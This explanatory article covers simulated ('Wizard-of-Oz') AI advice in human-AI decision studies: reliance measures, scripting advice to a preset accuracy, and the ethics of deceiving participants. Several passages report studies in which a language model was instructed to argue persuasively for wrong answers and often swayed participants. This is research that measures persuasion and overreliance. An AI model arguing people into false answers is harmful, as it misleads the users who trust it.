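# Wizard-of-Oz and simulated AI advice in studies of human-AI decision-making

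## What simulated AI advice is and how an advice experiment runs

Simulated AI advice is advice that researchers present to participants as the output of an AI system but whose content the researchers decide themselves. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction use it to study how people weigh a machine's recommendation against their own judgement, and whether they decide better with it than without it. Many papers call the method "Wizard of Oz", after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's novel. Strictly, the name refers to studies in which a hidden person produces what participants take to be the machine's output, but researchers also use it for studies in which the answers come from a prepared list.

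In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better*, by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), the participant reads a profile of an American from around 1994, listing age, gender, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. The participant predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then an AI's prediction appears with a short explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features that the explanation highlighted, as a check that they read it. Finally, the participant keeps or changes their first answer. The advice in this experiment came from real, though very simple, models, but the screen would look the same if the researchers had made up the advice.

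### The judge-advisor design

The sequence of answer, advice and second answer comes from the judge-advisor system, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The advisor offers an opinion, and the participant, as judge, alone makes the final decision. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about four-fifths of which used laboratory experiments. Participants usually answer a set of quantitative questions, see what one or more anonymous peers answered, and revise their own answers. AI advice studies replace the peers with a machine and keep the rest of the procedure much the same.

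As in the older work, participants usually have no say in whether they get advice, whereas someone using a chatbot has to decide to ask for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) partly addresses this. In some rounds of a forecasting task, participants could see an extra AI recommendation only if they typed in a code before a time limit ran out, so the researchers could distinguish wanting advice from getting it.

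With concurrent advice, the main alternative to the judge-advisor order, the advice is available from the start and the participant answers once. This is quicker to run, but researchers can't directly observe the participant's own judgement. In the formal model of *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), researchers observe a person's independent judgement when the recommendation comes late and must infer it otherwise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers it from a control group that saw no AI. Suppose 40% of the control group choose the answer that the AI recommends for some case, and 70% of the advised group choose it. The advice could have raised the share by 60 percentage points and raised it by 30, so the acceptance rate for that case is one half. This estimate applies to the case rather than to individual participants, because researchers can't tell which advised participants changed their minds.

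Asking people for a first answer can change how they use advice, though. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers with five answer options each. People without help got 33% right, and people who could open ChatGPT's answers at once got 49%. A third group could try each problem alone before being able to open the same answers, and their score rose from 38% on the first attempt to 67% on the second. ChatGPT's answers were accurate throughout, and this group opened about twice as many of them as the group with immediate access (1.33 per person against 0.63). A study that collects first answers may therefore make people more willing to consult the adviser before it measures how they use the advice.

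*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps, four used concurrent advice, and some used both.

### The usual measures, worked through on ten cases

The table shows ten invented cases from one participant on a yes-or-no task. The adviser's preset accuracy, which the researchers set in advance, is 70%.

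| Cases | First answer | Advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | right |
| 5, 6 | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The participant's accuracy is six out of ten before advice and seven after it, a gain of ten percentage points. The adviser alone also scores seven, so there is no complementarity, which would require the pair to beat the better of the two working alone. A participant who followed the advice exactly when it was correct would have scored nine.

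The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the advice matches the participant's first answer. Here they match on cases 1 to 4, where both are right, and case 10, where both are wrong, so the rate is 50%. Some papers instead report how often the final answer matches the advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the agreement fraction. Here it is 80%. The agreement rate measures the match before the advice can influence the participant, while the agreement fraction also reflects persuasion. A reader who confuses the two will think this participant far more compliant than they were.

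The rate of switching after disagreement is calculated only from cases 5 to 9, where the advice differs from the participant's first answer. The participant switches to the adviser's answer on cases 5, 6 and 8, so the rate is three out of five, or 60%. All three switches count equally toward the rate, although two corrected an error and one created an error.

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance as following incorrect advice and underreliance as not following correct advice. The adviser is wrong on cases 8, 9 and 10, and the participant ends up with the adviser's answer on 8 and 10, so overreliance is two out of three, or about 67%. The adviser is right on cases 1 to 7, and the participant rejects the advice only on case 7, so underreliance is one out of seven, or about 14%.

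In case 10, the participant was wrong before the advice appeared and stayed wrong, so it is odd to blame the adviser. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures that leave such cases out. Relative AI reliance is how often the participant switches to the right answer after starting wrong and receiving right advice (cases 5, 6 and 7), which is two out of three here. Relative self-reliance is how often the participant keeps the right answer after receiving wrong advice (cases 8 and 9), which is one out of two. If overreliance also counts only cases of initial disagreement, it falls from 67% to 50%. Another version, in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis, divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which gives one in five.

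The same ten cases therefore yield an overreliance of 67%, 50% or 20%, depending on the denominator, so a comparison of two studies needs to start with the denominators they use. The number of cases like case 10 also matters. That number depends on whether the adviser errs on the same cases as people do, which researchers partly control in a simulation.

Some designs make it impossible to measure overreliance or underreliance. In *Thinking Twice* the advice was never wrong, so participants could not overrely on it, and anything that got them to read more of it was bound to seem helpful. Likewise, participants cannot underrely on advice that is always wrong.

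When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. A participant who first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 118 has moved 18 of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the participant ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully.

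### Four ways of supplying the advice

This arithmetic is the same wherever the advice comes from, but the source affects what the researchers can control. The advice can come from a hidden person, a script, a programmed rule that reacts to the participant, or a replay of earlier output from a real model.

In a strict Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates what participants believe is an AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas of the trolley-problem family. In two groups, participants believed that an autonomous AI was working through the dilemmas alongside them, but a confederate was playing prerecorded audio in a synthetic, robotic voice, in an order fixed beforehand. One group heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning, such as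 an appeal to minimising harm. A third group faced six confederates on a video call who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answer, and a control group decided without any influence. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the voice or the six confederates chose an option that went against the prevailing norm. Participants then answered aloud and wrote their answer on their own form.

Venerina and colleagues scored conformity as the distance from reference answers, where a smaller distance meant more conformity. The distance was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but with about forty people in a group, that is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive. The index is also hard to follow, because the paper describes the reference answers as derived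 from the control group, whose choices the script was meant to oppose. A small distance can only mean conformity if the reference was the reverse of what the controls chose.

In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote down, with people going along with the crowd aloud but disagreeing on paper. The figure was 2.6% with the reasoning AI and 0.8% with the bare AI.

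The hidden person in this study timed the advice and made it credible, but the words came from a recording, so the content was fixed. Of the usual measures, only agreement with the advice fits this study, judged by comparison with other people, because participants gave no initial answer before the advice and a moral dilemma has no correct answer to score against.

Scripted advice needs no operator. Researchers choose the advice for each case before the session, and the software displays it. Scripts can create situations that real models would seldom produce. The forecasting task in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* has two advisers, a company's AI and the participant's personal AI. In some rounds, the researchers set the two AIs' numbers at equal distances on opposite sides of the true outcome. A script lets researchers set the advice's exact accuracy, but not how often it agrees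 with participants, because they don't know what participants will answer when they write the script.

Contingent advice closes that gap because researchers set it after the participant answers. In one experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants first answered questions and rated their confidence. The researchers then selected the three correct answers and two incorrect answers that each participant was most confident in. Over four introductory trials, the assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the helpful condition, it always argued for the correct answer, so it agreed with participants when they were right and contradicted them when they were wrong. In the unhelpful condition, it contradicted them when they were right and agreed when they were wrong. On the last trial, the assistant contradicted the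 correct answer that the participant was most sure of. Participants' average confidence in that answer was 95%. The researchers could not have written this advice in advance because it depended on what each participant knew.

Replayed advice is output recorded from a real model and shown to participants for the same cases. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) allows a direct comparison between replayed and live advice. In Study 1a, participants who asked for advice got a live reply from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. Study 1b used the same six questions, but participants got a reply chosen at random from three that the model had given to that question in Study 1a. Replaying the advice spared participants failed queries and long waits.

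Replay also includes a real model's mistakes, on whichever cases the model got wrong. Researchers can still choose a model by its accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba trained a large collection of decision trees, which are simple models that reach a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions. For each task, they used as advisers the 30 to 36 trees that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, a preset accuracy of 70%.

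### From the listening typewriter to the fallible adviser

Researchers first used the method to simulate machines that did not exist yet. In the 1960s the design researcher Nigel Cross studied "simulated" computer-aided design systems in which a person answered the user's requests over closed-circuit television. John F. Kelley named the technique around 1980, during dissertation work at Johns Hopkins University on a calendar program that took instructions in typed English. In the early sessions Kelley looked up the data and wrote every reply by hand, out of the participant's sight. Kelley then replaced these interventions piece by piece with code, until the program could run without them. At about the same time, John Gould and colleagues at IBM used a hidden typist to simulate a typewriter that took dictation, long before speech recognition could do so.

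Those Wizard-of-Oz experimenters wanted to know how people would talk to a capable machine, so the wizard mostly had to act like one. In advice studies, researchers instead make the machine wrong on purpose, a set number of times, to see how people respond. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describe the method as researchers creating the model's output by hand, and don't mention a hidden operator. They list several uses for it, among them adjusting the adviser's accuracy, controlling the type of error it makes and trying out styles of explanation.

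A minority of studies simulate the AI, but the practice is not rare. More than 80 papers passed the screening for a survey by Lai and colleagues, who list eleven as Wizard-of-Oz studies. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis count simulated systems in 7 of 22 studies and actual systems in the other 15. The difference between these shares, roughly an eighth and roughly a third, does not show a trend, because the 2026 review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Both counts probably understate how often researchers choose the adviser's accuracy, because a study like Tsuchiya and Baba's, which used real models picked for their score, would most naturally count as using an actual system.

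## When to simulate the advice and when to use a working model

Researchers simulate an AI adviser mainly because they have no model that can do the task, or can't control the mistakes of the one they have. Language models have greatly reduced the first problem. The second is getting harder because better models make mistakes less often, so researchers have to wait longer to observe one.

### What researchers gain from simulating

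Until recently, a researcher who wanted an AI to suggest healthier ingredients from a photo of someone's dinner had to collect data, train a model and build an interface before learning anything about the people using it. Simulating the advice avoids much of this work, which is the first reason Lai and colleagues give for the method's popularity.

Economists tend to avoid the problem by choosing easier tasks for the machine. In *The AI behind the curtain*, the economist Jason Collins (2026) describes how they fit a statistical model to a ready-made dataset, such as one on student achievement, in a few lines of code. Such models usually beat human judgement by so much that people do best to hand over the decision. That suits a study of whether people avoid algorithms, but it leaves little room to study how a person and a machine might combine the information each has.

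Control over errors is the stronger reason to simulate advice. A model that is right 97% of the time makes an average of 1.2 mistakes in a session of 40 trials, and about 30% of participants never see one. Ten mistakes per participant is not many for estimating how often that person follows bad advice, but showing that many would take about 333 trials (10 divided by 0.03). Researchers who script the advice can fit ten mistakes into 40 trials, though the adviser is then right only 75% of the time.

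Researchers who only need a group average can pool data across participants. Two hundred people doing 40 trials each would see about 240 mistakes in total. But if everyone works through the same 40 cases, nearly all of those mistakes will come from one or two cases, and the study will mostly measure how people react to those.

A script also gives everyone the same advice, whereas a live model might phrase it differently for each person. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants tried out an AI assistant for Reddit and believed that it was producing its output during the session. Everyone in a given condition read the same output, which the researchers had generated beforehand with Claude 4.8. The researchers had also used ChatGPT to write the comments on the Reddit page, and nothing that participants typed reached the real Reddit.

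Researchers can also simulate systems that nobody has built yet. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues wanted a chatbot good enough that their findings would still apply once real chatbots improved. They hired five customer-support workers on the freelancing site Upwork to pose as a travel-booking bot. The workers looked up hotels and flights in a database and used template replies for common exchanges. The researchers' descriptions of the bot ranged from a "toddler" to a "trained professional travel assistant", and the workers didn't know which description each participant had read. Participants who read descriptions suggesting low competence were more willing to keep using the bot afterwards (4.25 on a five-point scale, against 3.42 for descriptions suggesting high competence), although the same workers played the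 bot in both cases. A real chatbot in 2020 would probably have made mistakes that confused the comparison.

### The meal planner

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) say they trained no model because they wanted to control the type and number of errors the AI made. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 199. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates, choosing each time from about ten options. The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

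Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions, and the first question in each block was for practice. The AI was preset to be wrong on three of the other twelve, for an accuracy of 75%. Each time it erred, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-highest, which had few carbohydrates. An attentive participant could catch this by comparing the photo with the AI's list.

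The study compared two kinds of interface. One kind showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. The other kind made participants click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise, as in the judge-advisor design. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before they see the advice or while they weigh it. The table gives the share of answers in which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

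| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who got its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the cognitive forcing groups. Both did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Both also scored well below the 75% that the simulated AI achieved alone, so there was no complementarity.

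Cognitive forcing helped a great deal on the questions with wrong advice, yet the two families tied overall. A rough estimate from the table is that, on the other nine questions, where the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with advice at once and 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing thus raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. These effects nearly cancel out at the preset AI accuracy of 75%. If people behaved the same way with other advisers, cognitive forcing would lower their overall score by about four points with a 97% accurate adviser and raise it by about seven with one that was right half the time. People would probably adjust to a better or worse adviser, and the five-point loss could be noise. Still, the study's answer to whether cognitive forcing is a good idea depends heavily on the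 AI accuracy the researchers chose.

The researchers also chose which meals the AI would get wrong. People without AI picked the right ingredient on 49% of those meals and about 40% of the rest, so the AI's errors fell on meals that were, if anything, slightly easier for people. A real image classifier might have failed on the same meals that people found hard. Lai and colleagues warn that real models behave in complex ways that are hard to imitate by hand, and that a study may not generalise if its imitation is poor.

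### Why economists forbid what psychologists allow

The meal planner's screens presented its suggestions as coming from an AI that had looked at the photos. This is common practice in human-computer interaction research, but an experimental economist would struggle to publish a study that did it.

Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, traces the economists' ban on deception to Vernon Smith and Charlie Plott, two founders of experimental economics. Smith thought deception was immoral. The early experimenters also wanted to convince economic theorists that their work was more rigorous than the psychologists'. The main reasons today are practical. Economic experiments pay people according to their choices, and the payments only motivate people who expect to receive them. If a laboratory gets a reputation for lying, its participants may stop believing the instructions. That would also harm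 other researchers who use the same participants, which Gneezy considers the strongest argument for the ban.

The American Psychological Association accepts deception only where no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must then explain the deception to participants as early as they can and let them withdraw their data. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* mentions a common defence of deception, that people who know what a study is about may behave differently. This defence fits simulated advice well, because participants who knew that the researchers had planted an error in every fourth recommendation would presumably look for the errors.

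*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), a study in which an assistant was instructed to argue for right or wrong answers, gives an example of a thorough debriefing. The consent form warned participants that the study required some deception. At the end, they learned that their adviser had been a language model instructed to argue for particular positions, and they received the correct answer to every question they had seen. Providing the answers matters when the advice was deliberately false, because some people will have believed it. In online studies, anyone who closes the browser halfway through misses the debriefing and may keep the false belief.

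Debriefing also tells participants, though, that researchers lie to them. Many workers on platforms like Mechanical Turk take part in studies all day, and Collins worries that after enough debriefings they may doubt everything they read, including instructions from economists who have never deceived participants.

The evidence on whether deceiving participants affects later studies is mixed. Gneezy describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), who deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone back for another study. Fewer of the deceived participants returned, and many of those who did played differently. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a more reassuring study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019), who gave economic games to more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools. People who had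 experienced deception before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Krasnow and colleagues could not test people who had already left the pool in annoyance, and Jamison and colleagues found that some people do leave. Jamison and colleagues also created the deception themselves, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than asking people about past deception. But both studies used economic games, and neither tested how people who have already met several fake AIs treat another one.

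Gneezy thinks economists should keep the full ban on deception in their physical laboratories, where they can protect a reputation, and relax it online, where participants can hardly tell one discipline from another. Online, researchers would follow a "no-lying" rule, under which they could leave things out or even mislead people as long as they said nothing false.

### The average that became an algorithm

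Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had already tried something like this. To test whether people take advice differently when it comes from an algorithm, they gave identical advice two different labels. In one experiment, which Collins describes in detail, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photo and then received advice of 163 pounds. Some read that this was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, while others read that an algorithm had run calculations based on earlier participants' estimates. Both statements were true because the algorithm just averaged the estimates.

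Logg and colleagues present this as a way to avoid deception. Collins is unconvinced, particularly by another experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, "an algorithm" estimated from a written description how attractive someone would seem to another person. The estimate was again an average of what other people had said, but a reader would more naturally imagine software that analyses text.

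Gneezy defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as giving the listener a belief that the speaker thinks is untrue. By these definitions, Logg and colleagues told no lies, but they deceived their participants if they expected them to picture something more sophisticated than an average. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, argues that economists have no good reason to treat lying and deception so differently, because participants who find out that true statements misled them may be as distrustful next time as those who were lied to.

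The wording let the researchers give identical advice under both labels, but it gave them little control over what participants took "algorithm" to mean. Many people would now imagine something like ChatGPT, whatever they imagined in 2019, and that alone could change the result of a replication.

Gneezy mentions a more open solution, used by Eckel and Wilson (2007). They told participants that some of the other players were real and some simulated, had them play against both, and paid them only for the games with real players. An advice study could likewise tell participants that some recommendations come from a working model and some from the researchers, and pay for accuracy only on the model's recommendations. This would avoid deception, but participants would know that some of the errors might be planted, which could well make them less trusting than ordinary users.

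### Do participants believe in the AI?

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a group of confederates gave wrong answers to see whether the participant would join in. Collins notes that participants who suspected a trick conformed less. Participants who realize that an AI is simulated might likewise follow its advice less than they would follow a real AI's.

About one participant in ten doubted the deception in studies that asked. Khadpe and colleagues asked people how they thought the travel bot worked, without hinting that it might be human. Thirteen suspected a person, usually after the worker had made a typing error or replied slowly. The paper reports this as 10.4%, although 13 of the 153 participants implied by its final sample would be 8.5%. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a similar deception, in which people bargained over ten rounds with human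 opponents, some of whom were labelled "AI". Afterwards, 204 of 2,227 participants (9.2%) said they had doubted it.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The Association for Psychological Science cautions that nobody has experimentally verified the questions researchers use to detect suspicion. Asking directly may also make participants suspicious, and some who already were may not admit it for fear of losing their payment.

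The doubts may be stronger when the advice is deliberately bad. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some participants had an assistant that was wrong in all four introductory conversations. On a seven-point scale, they gave 5.7 to the explanation that it was making errors and 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The consent form had warned them about deception, which may have helped them guess.

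Many researchers exclude participants who suspect the AI is simulated, as Khadpe and colleagues did, but in an advice study this can bias the results. Suppose 100 people see wrong advice and 50 follow it. Ten of the others become suspicious because the advice is so bad. Excluding those ten raises measured overreliance from 50% to 56%, because it removes some of the people best at spotting errors. It is safer to report the results both with and without them.

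Participants who believe in the AI may change their behaviour before it has helped them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the puzzles to support them, although there was no AI. These people expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. The link between expectations and performance is only a correlation, and good puzzle-solvers presumably expect to do well anyway.

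Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested 64 people on telling apart similar letters, such as E and F, that flashed for a twentieth of a second. Participants wore electrodes and believed that an AI was adjusting the task to their stress level during half of the trials. They did somewhat better on average in those trials, even in a group who had read that the system made people perform worse and feel more stressed.

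The latest of these experiments found no such benefit. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In two of the three rounds they believed that AI was improving the cursor's movement, and the researchers staged a small connection error to make this convincing. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy, workload and ratings of the mouse hardly differed. With 28 people, the study could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one.

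Announcing an AI reliably raises people's expectations but probably improves their performance little, if at all. However, none of these sham AIs gave advice. A study that compares people with and without a simulated adviser measures the combined effect of the advice and the announcement. The comparison between the meal planner's two families of interface avoids this problem because everyone in it was shown an AI.

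### Collins's critique and the language-model wizard

Collins's main objection to simulating an AI, beyond the ethics of deceiving people, is that the findings apply to real AIs only if participants believed the fake was real and behaved as they would have with a real one. Researchers rarely test either assumption. They used to be able to say that they couldn't build a working AI, but Collins argues that language models have weakened this excuse, and that researchers could avoid most of the deception with some thought and work.

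The psychologists' rule also applies here, because it allows deception only where there is no feasible alternative. A researcher who wants to simulate a meal planner in 2026 has to explain why a real one won't do, and can no longer convincingly say that it was too hard to build.

Collins concedes, however, that researchers give up control when they switch to a language model, and says that few of the ChatGPT experiments so far have taught us much about human-AI interaction or were still current when they came out. For example, the assistant in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* ran on a February 2025 preview of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already deprecated when the paper appeared in November 2026. Anyone can rerun a script, although participants' views of AI may have changed since the original study.

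The loss of control is the more serious objection, and I think Collins dismisses it too quickly as a matter of effort.

Working models make fewer mistakes today than in 2021, which makes it harder to use them to study how people handle wrong advice. A model that is 97% accurate will err on only about 3 in 100 ordinary cases, however the study is designed.

A possible compromise is to let a language model play the wizard. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to play a chatbot that persuades people to buy electric vehicles, electrify their homes or donate to charity. They suggest that the wizard first talk to other copies of the model playing the participants, so that researchers can find its faults without exposing anyone to them, and then talk to people. In 131 trial conversations the wizard was polite and almost never toxic, but its messages grew more alike as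 the conversations went on, and some conversations drifted off course. A model can hold many conversations at once, and researchers don't have to pay it an hourly wage, whereas Khadpe and colleagues paid their workers $10 to $20 an hour.

The GPT-4.5 study fixed which answer the model had to defend but let the model choose the wording. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had already given four wrong answers still persuaded them on the last question 61% of the time, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also reports that live conversations were substantially more persuasive than a single line stating the assistant's answer. A study that shows people one scripted line may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot would sway them.

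A model instructed to argue for a wrong answer differs from one that makes a mistake without being told to. GPT-4.5 had trouble defending some of the wrong answers coherently, which may have revealed that they were wrong. A model making its own mistake might argue more smoothly, or it might hedge. Researchers who use a language model as the wizard control whether the advice is right, but they still have to check whether its errors resemble real ones.

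### Choosing by research question

Simulated advice is a good choice for studying the effects of an interface, because every version of the interface needs the same advice with the same mistakes. Replaying a real model's output also keeps the advice the same, with less deception. Either way, researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that readers can repeat the meal planner calculation and see whether the interface would still help with a more accurate adviser.

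Researchers who want to study the effect of a particular error will usually have to simulate the advice. Comparing confident mistakes with hesitant ones, for example, requires many of both on comparable cases, and a good model will make too few. A script is enough for one-line recommendations, but conversational advice requires a language model instructed to make the error. These studies measure how people respond to the error when it occurs, but not how often they will encounter it.

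A study of how well people will do with a system that an organisation plans to deploy needs to use that system. In a simulation, the researchers choose the adviser's accuracy, so the joint score of person and machine partly reflects their choice. Researchers should use the version that people will work with, report its name and date, and draw cases in the proportions found in practice. Most participants will then see very few errors, as they would at work. Giving each participant a different set of cases spreads those errors over many cases, so the result doesn't depend on one or two.

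## Scripting advice to a preset accuracy

Researchers who script an adviser have to decide what it will recommend in each case and whether it will be right. Papers usually summarize this as a single percentage, such as "the AI was 75% accurate", which in a study with 20 yes-or-no cases means the adviser was right on 15. The percentage doesn't show which cases the adviser gets wrong, when the errors come, or what participants know about them.

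### The cases and the level of accuracy

Researchers first need cases with known answers and a pilot group that answers them without advice. If the pilot group scores 60%, advice that is right 75% of the time is worth considering but still leaves room for people's own judgment to help. If the group scores 90%, people would usually do better to ignore the same advice.

The unaided score is also needed to interpret the results. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people judge whether two photos showed the same man. The advice came from Facenet, an openly available face-recognition model that was right on about 93% of the pairs. In one block of trials with AI advice, 40 participants scored higher than the model, but 30 did so in the block without AI, so the first figure alone does not show complementarity.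 When people and the model are this close in accuracy, many participants will outscore it through skill or luck, whether or not the advice helps them.

An adviser scripted to be 75% accurate makes five errors in 20 cases, so each participant's overreliance can only be a multiple of 20%. This is good enough for comparing groups but is a crude measure of any one person.

### A fixed number of errors or a random draw

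The easiest script to program gives each piece of advice an independent 75% chance of being right, so the accuracy participants see will vary. Over 20 pieces of advice, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 20, or about 10 percentage points. Only one participant in five would see exactly five errors. About 9% would see two or fewer, for an observed accuracy of at least 90%, and about 10% would see eight or more, for an observed accuracy of at most 60%.

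These differences are tolerable when comparing two large groups, because they average out. With 50 people in each group, the average accuracies the groups see would typically differ by about two percentage points. The differences are a bigger problem for individual scores. Someone who followed one wrong recommendation out of two gets the same overreliance score as someone who followed four out of eight, though the first score is based on much less evidence.

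Fixing the number of mistakes at five removes this variation and is the better choice for most studies. The exception is a study in which participants can work out the number. If they know that the adviser will make five mistakes, and they learn after every trial whether it was right, they can safely follow all its advice after the fifth mistake. Random draws avoid this problem, so they suit experiments on how people learn an adviser's reliability from feedback.

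Researchers can also fix the number of errors in each part of a session. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the AI made three wrong predictions in every block of 40 face pairs, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Each block also included an attention check in which the AI called a man's face and a woman's face a match. If the check was in addition to the 40 pairs, the AI was right on 37 of 41, or 90%. Participants presumably counted this obvious mistake against the AI along with the others.

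### Which cases get the errors, and in what order

The simplest option is to give every participant wrong advice on the same five cases. But those cases may be odd in some way, and the researchers then couldn't separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of the cases. Kokje and colleagues had this problem with their real model, and caution that only 14 of their 192 face pairs came with a wrong prediction.

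A script can rotate the errors so that the wrong advice doesn't always fall on the same cases. With 20 cases and five errors, for example, the researchers divide the cases into four sets of five and write four versions of the script, each with wrong advice on a different set. Every participant still sees five errors, but each case comes with wrong advice for a quarter of the participants and right advice for the rest, so the researchers can compare the same case with good and bad advice. However, rotation makes errors as common on easy cases as on hard ones, which is seldom true of real advisers and can affect how many errors people catch.

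The order of correct and incorrect advice also needs some care. If the software shuffles the trials, about 19% of participants will see no error in the first five, while 37% will see two or more, so the two groups will start with quite different impressions of the adviser. Placing one error at random within each block of four trials gives everyone a similar start, although participants who get feedback might notice how regular the errors are.

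Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching study in which Fysh and Bindemann (2018) deliberately began with a round where the AI was always right and participants got feedback on their performance. Participants came to rely on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was later wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposedly new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

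The simulated AI was 76% accurate over the whole session, but it made none of its 12 errors in the first ten trials. Putting the errors in random order would produce a start like that only about one time in twenty. The perfect start may explain some of the drop, but it's hard to know how much because no group of radiologists saw the errors from the beginning.

Practice trials can also give participants evidence of the adviser's accuracy, if they practise with it and learn the right answers. Researchers can have participants practise without the adviser, or make it err at the same rate as in the main trials. For an adviser that is 75% accurate, that means one mistake in four practice trials.

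### What a single accuracy figure can hide

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) used a simulated AI with an accuracy of 0.75, which they describe as similar to earlier work. They cite, among others, the meal-planner experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the AI was plainly wrong on three of twelve questions, though the augmented-reality study used a different script.

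The 32 participants wore a headset in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, given the walk and the queue. The best machine earned one point, either of two middling machines half a point, and the worst machine nothing. In eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. Its suggestions averaged 0.75 points, although only 62.5% of them were for the best machine.

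Other scripts would have reached the same average.

| Best machine | Middling machine | Worst machine | Average score | Chances to overrely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues count accepting any suggestion short of the best as overreliance, so the last column gives the number of trials on which overreliance was possible. Participants would probably treat an adviser that is badly wrong twice differently from one that is slightly wrong four times, and the overreliance figures would certainly differ.

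The AI's accuracy also has to be compared with the score from guessing. Picking coffee machines at random would average 0.5, so the AI was halfway between guessing and a perfect score. In the meal planner, which had about ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%.

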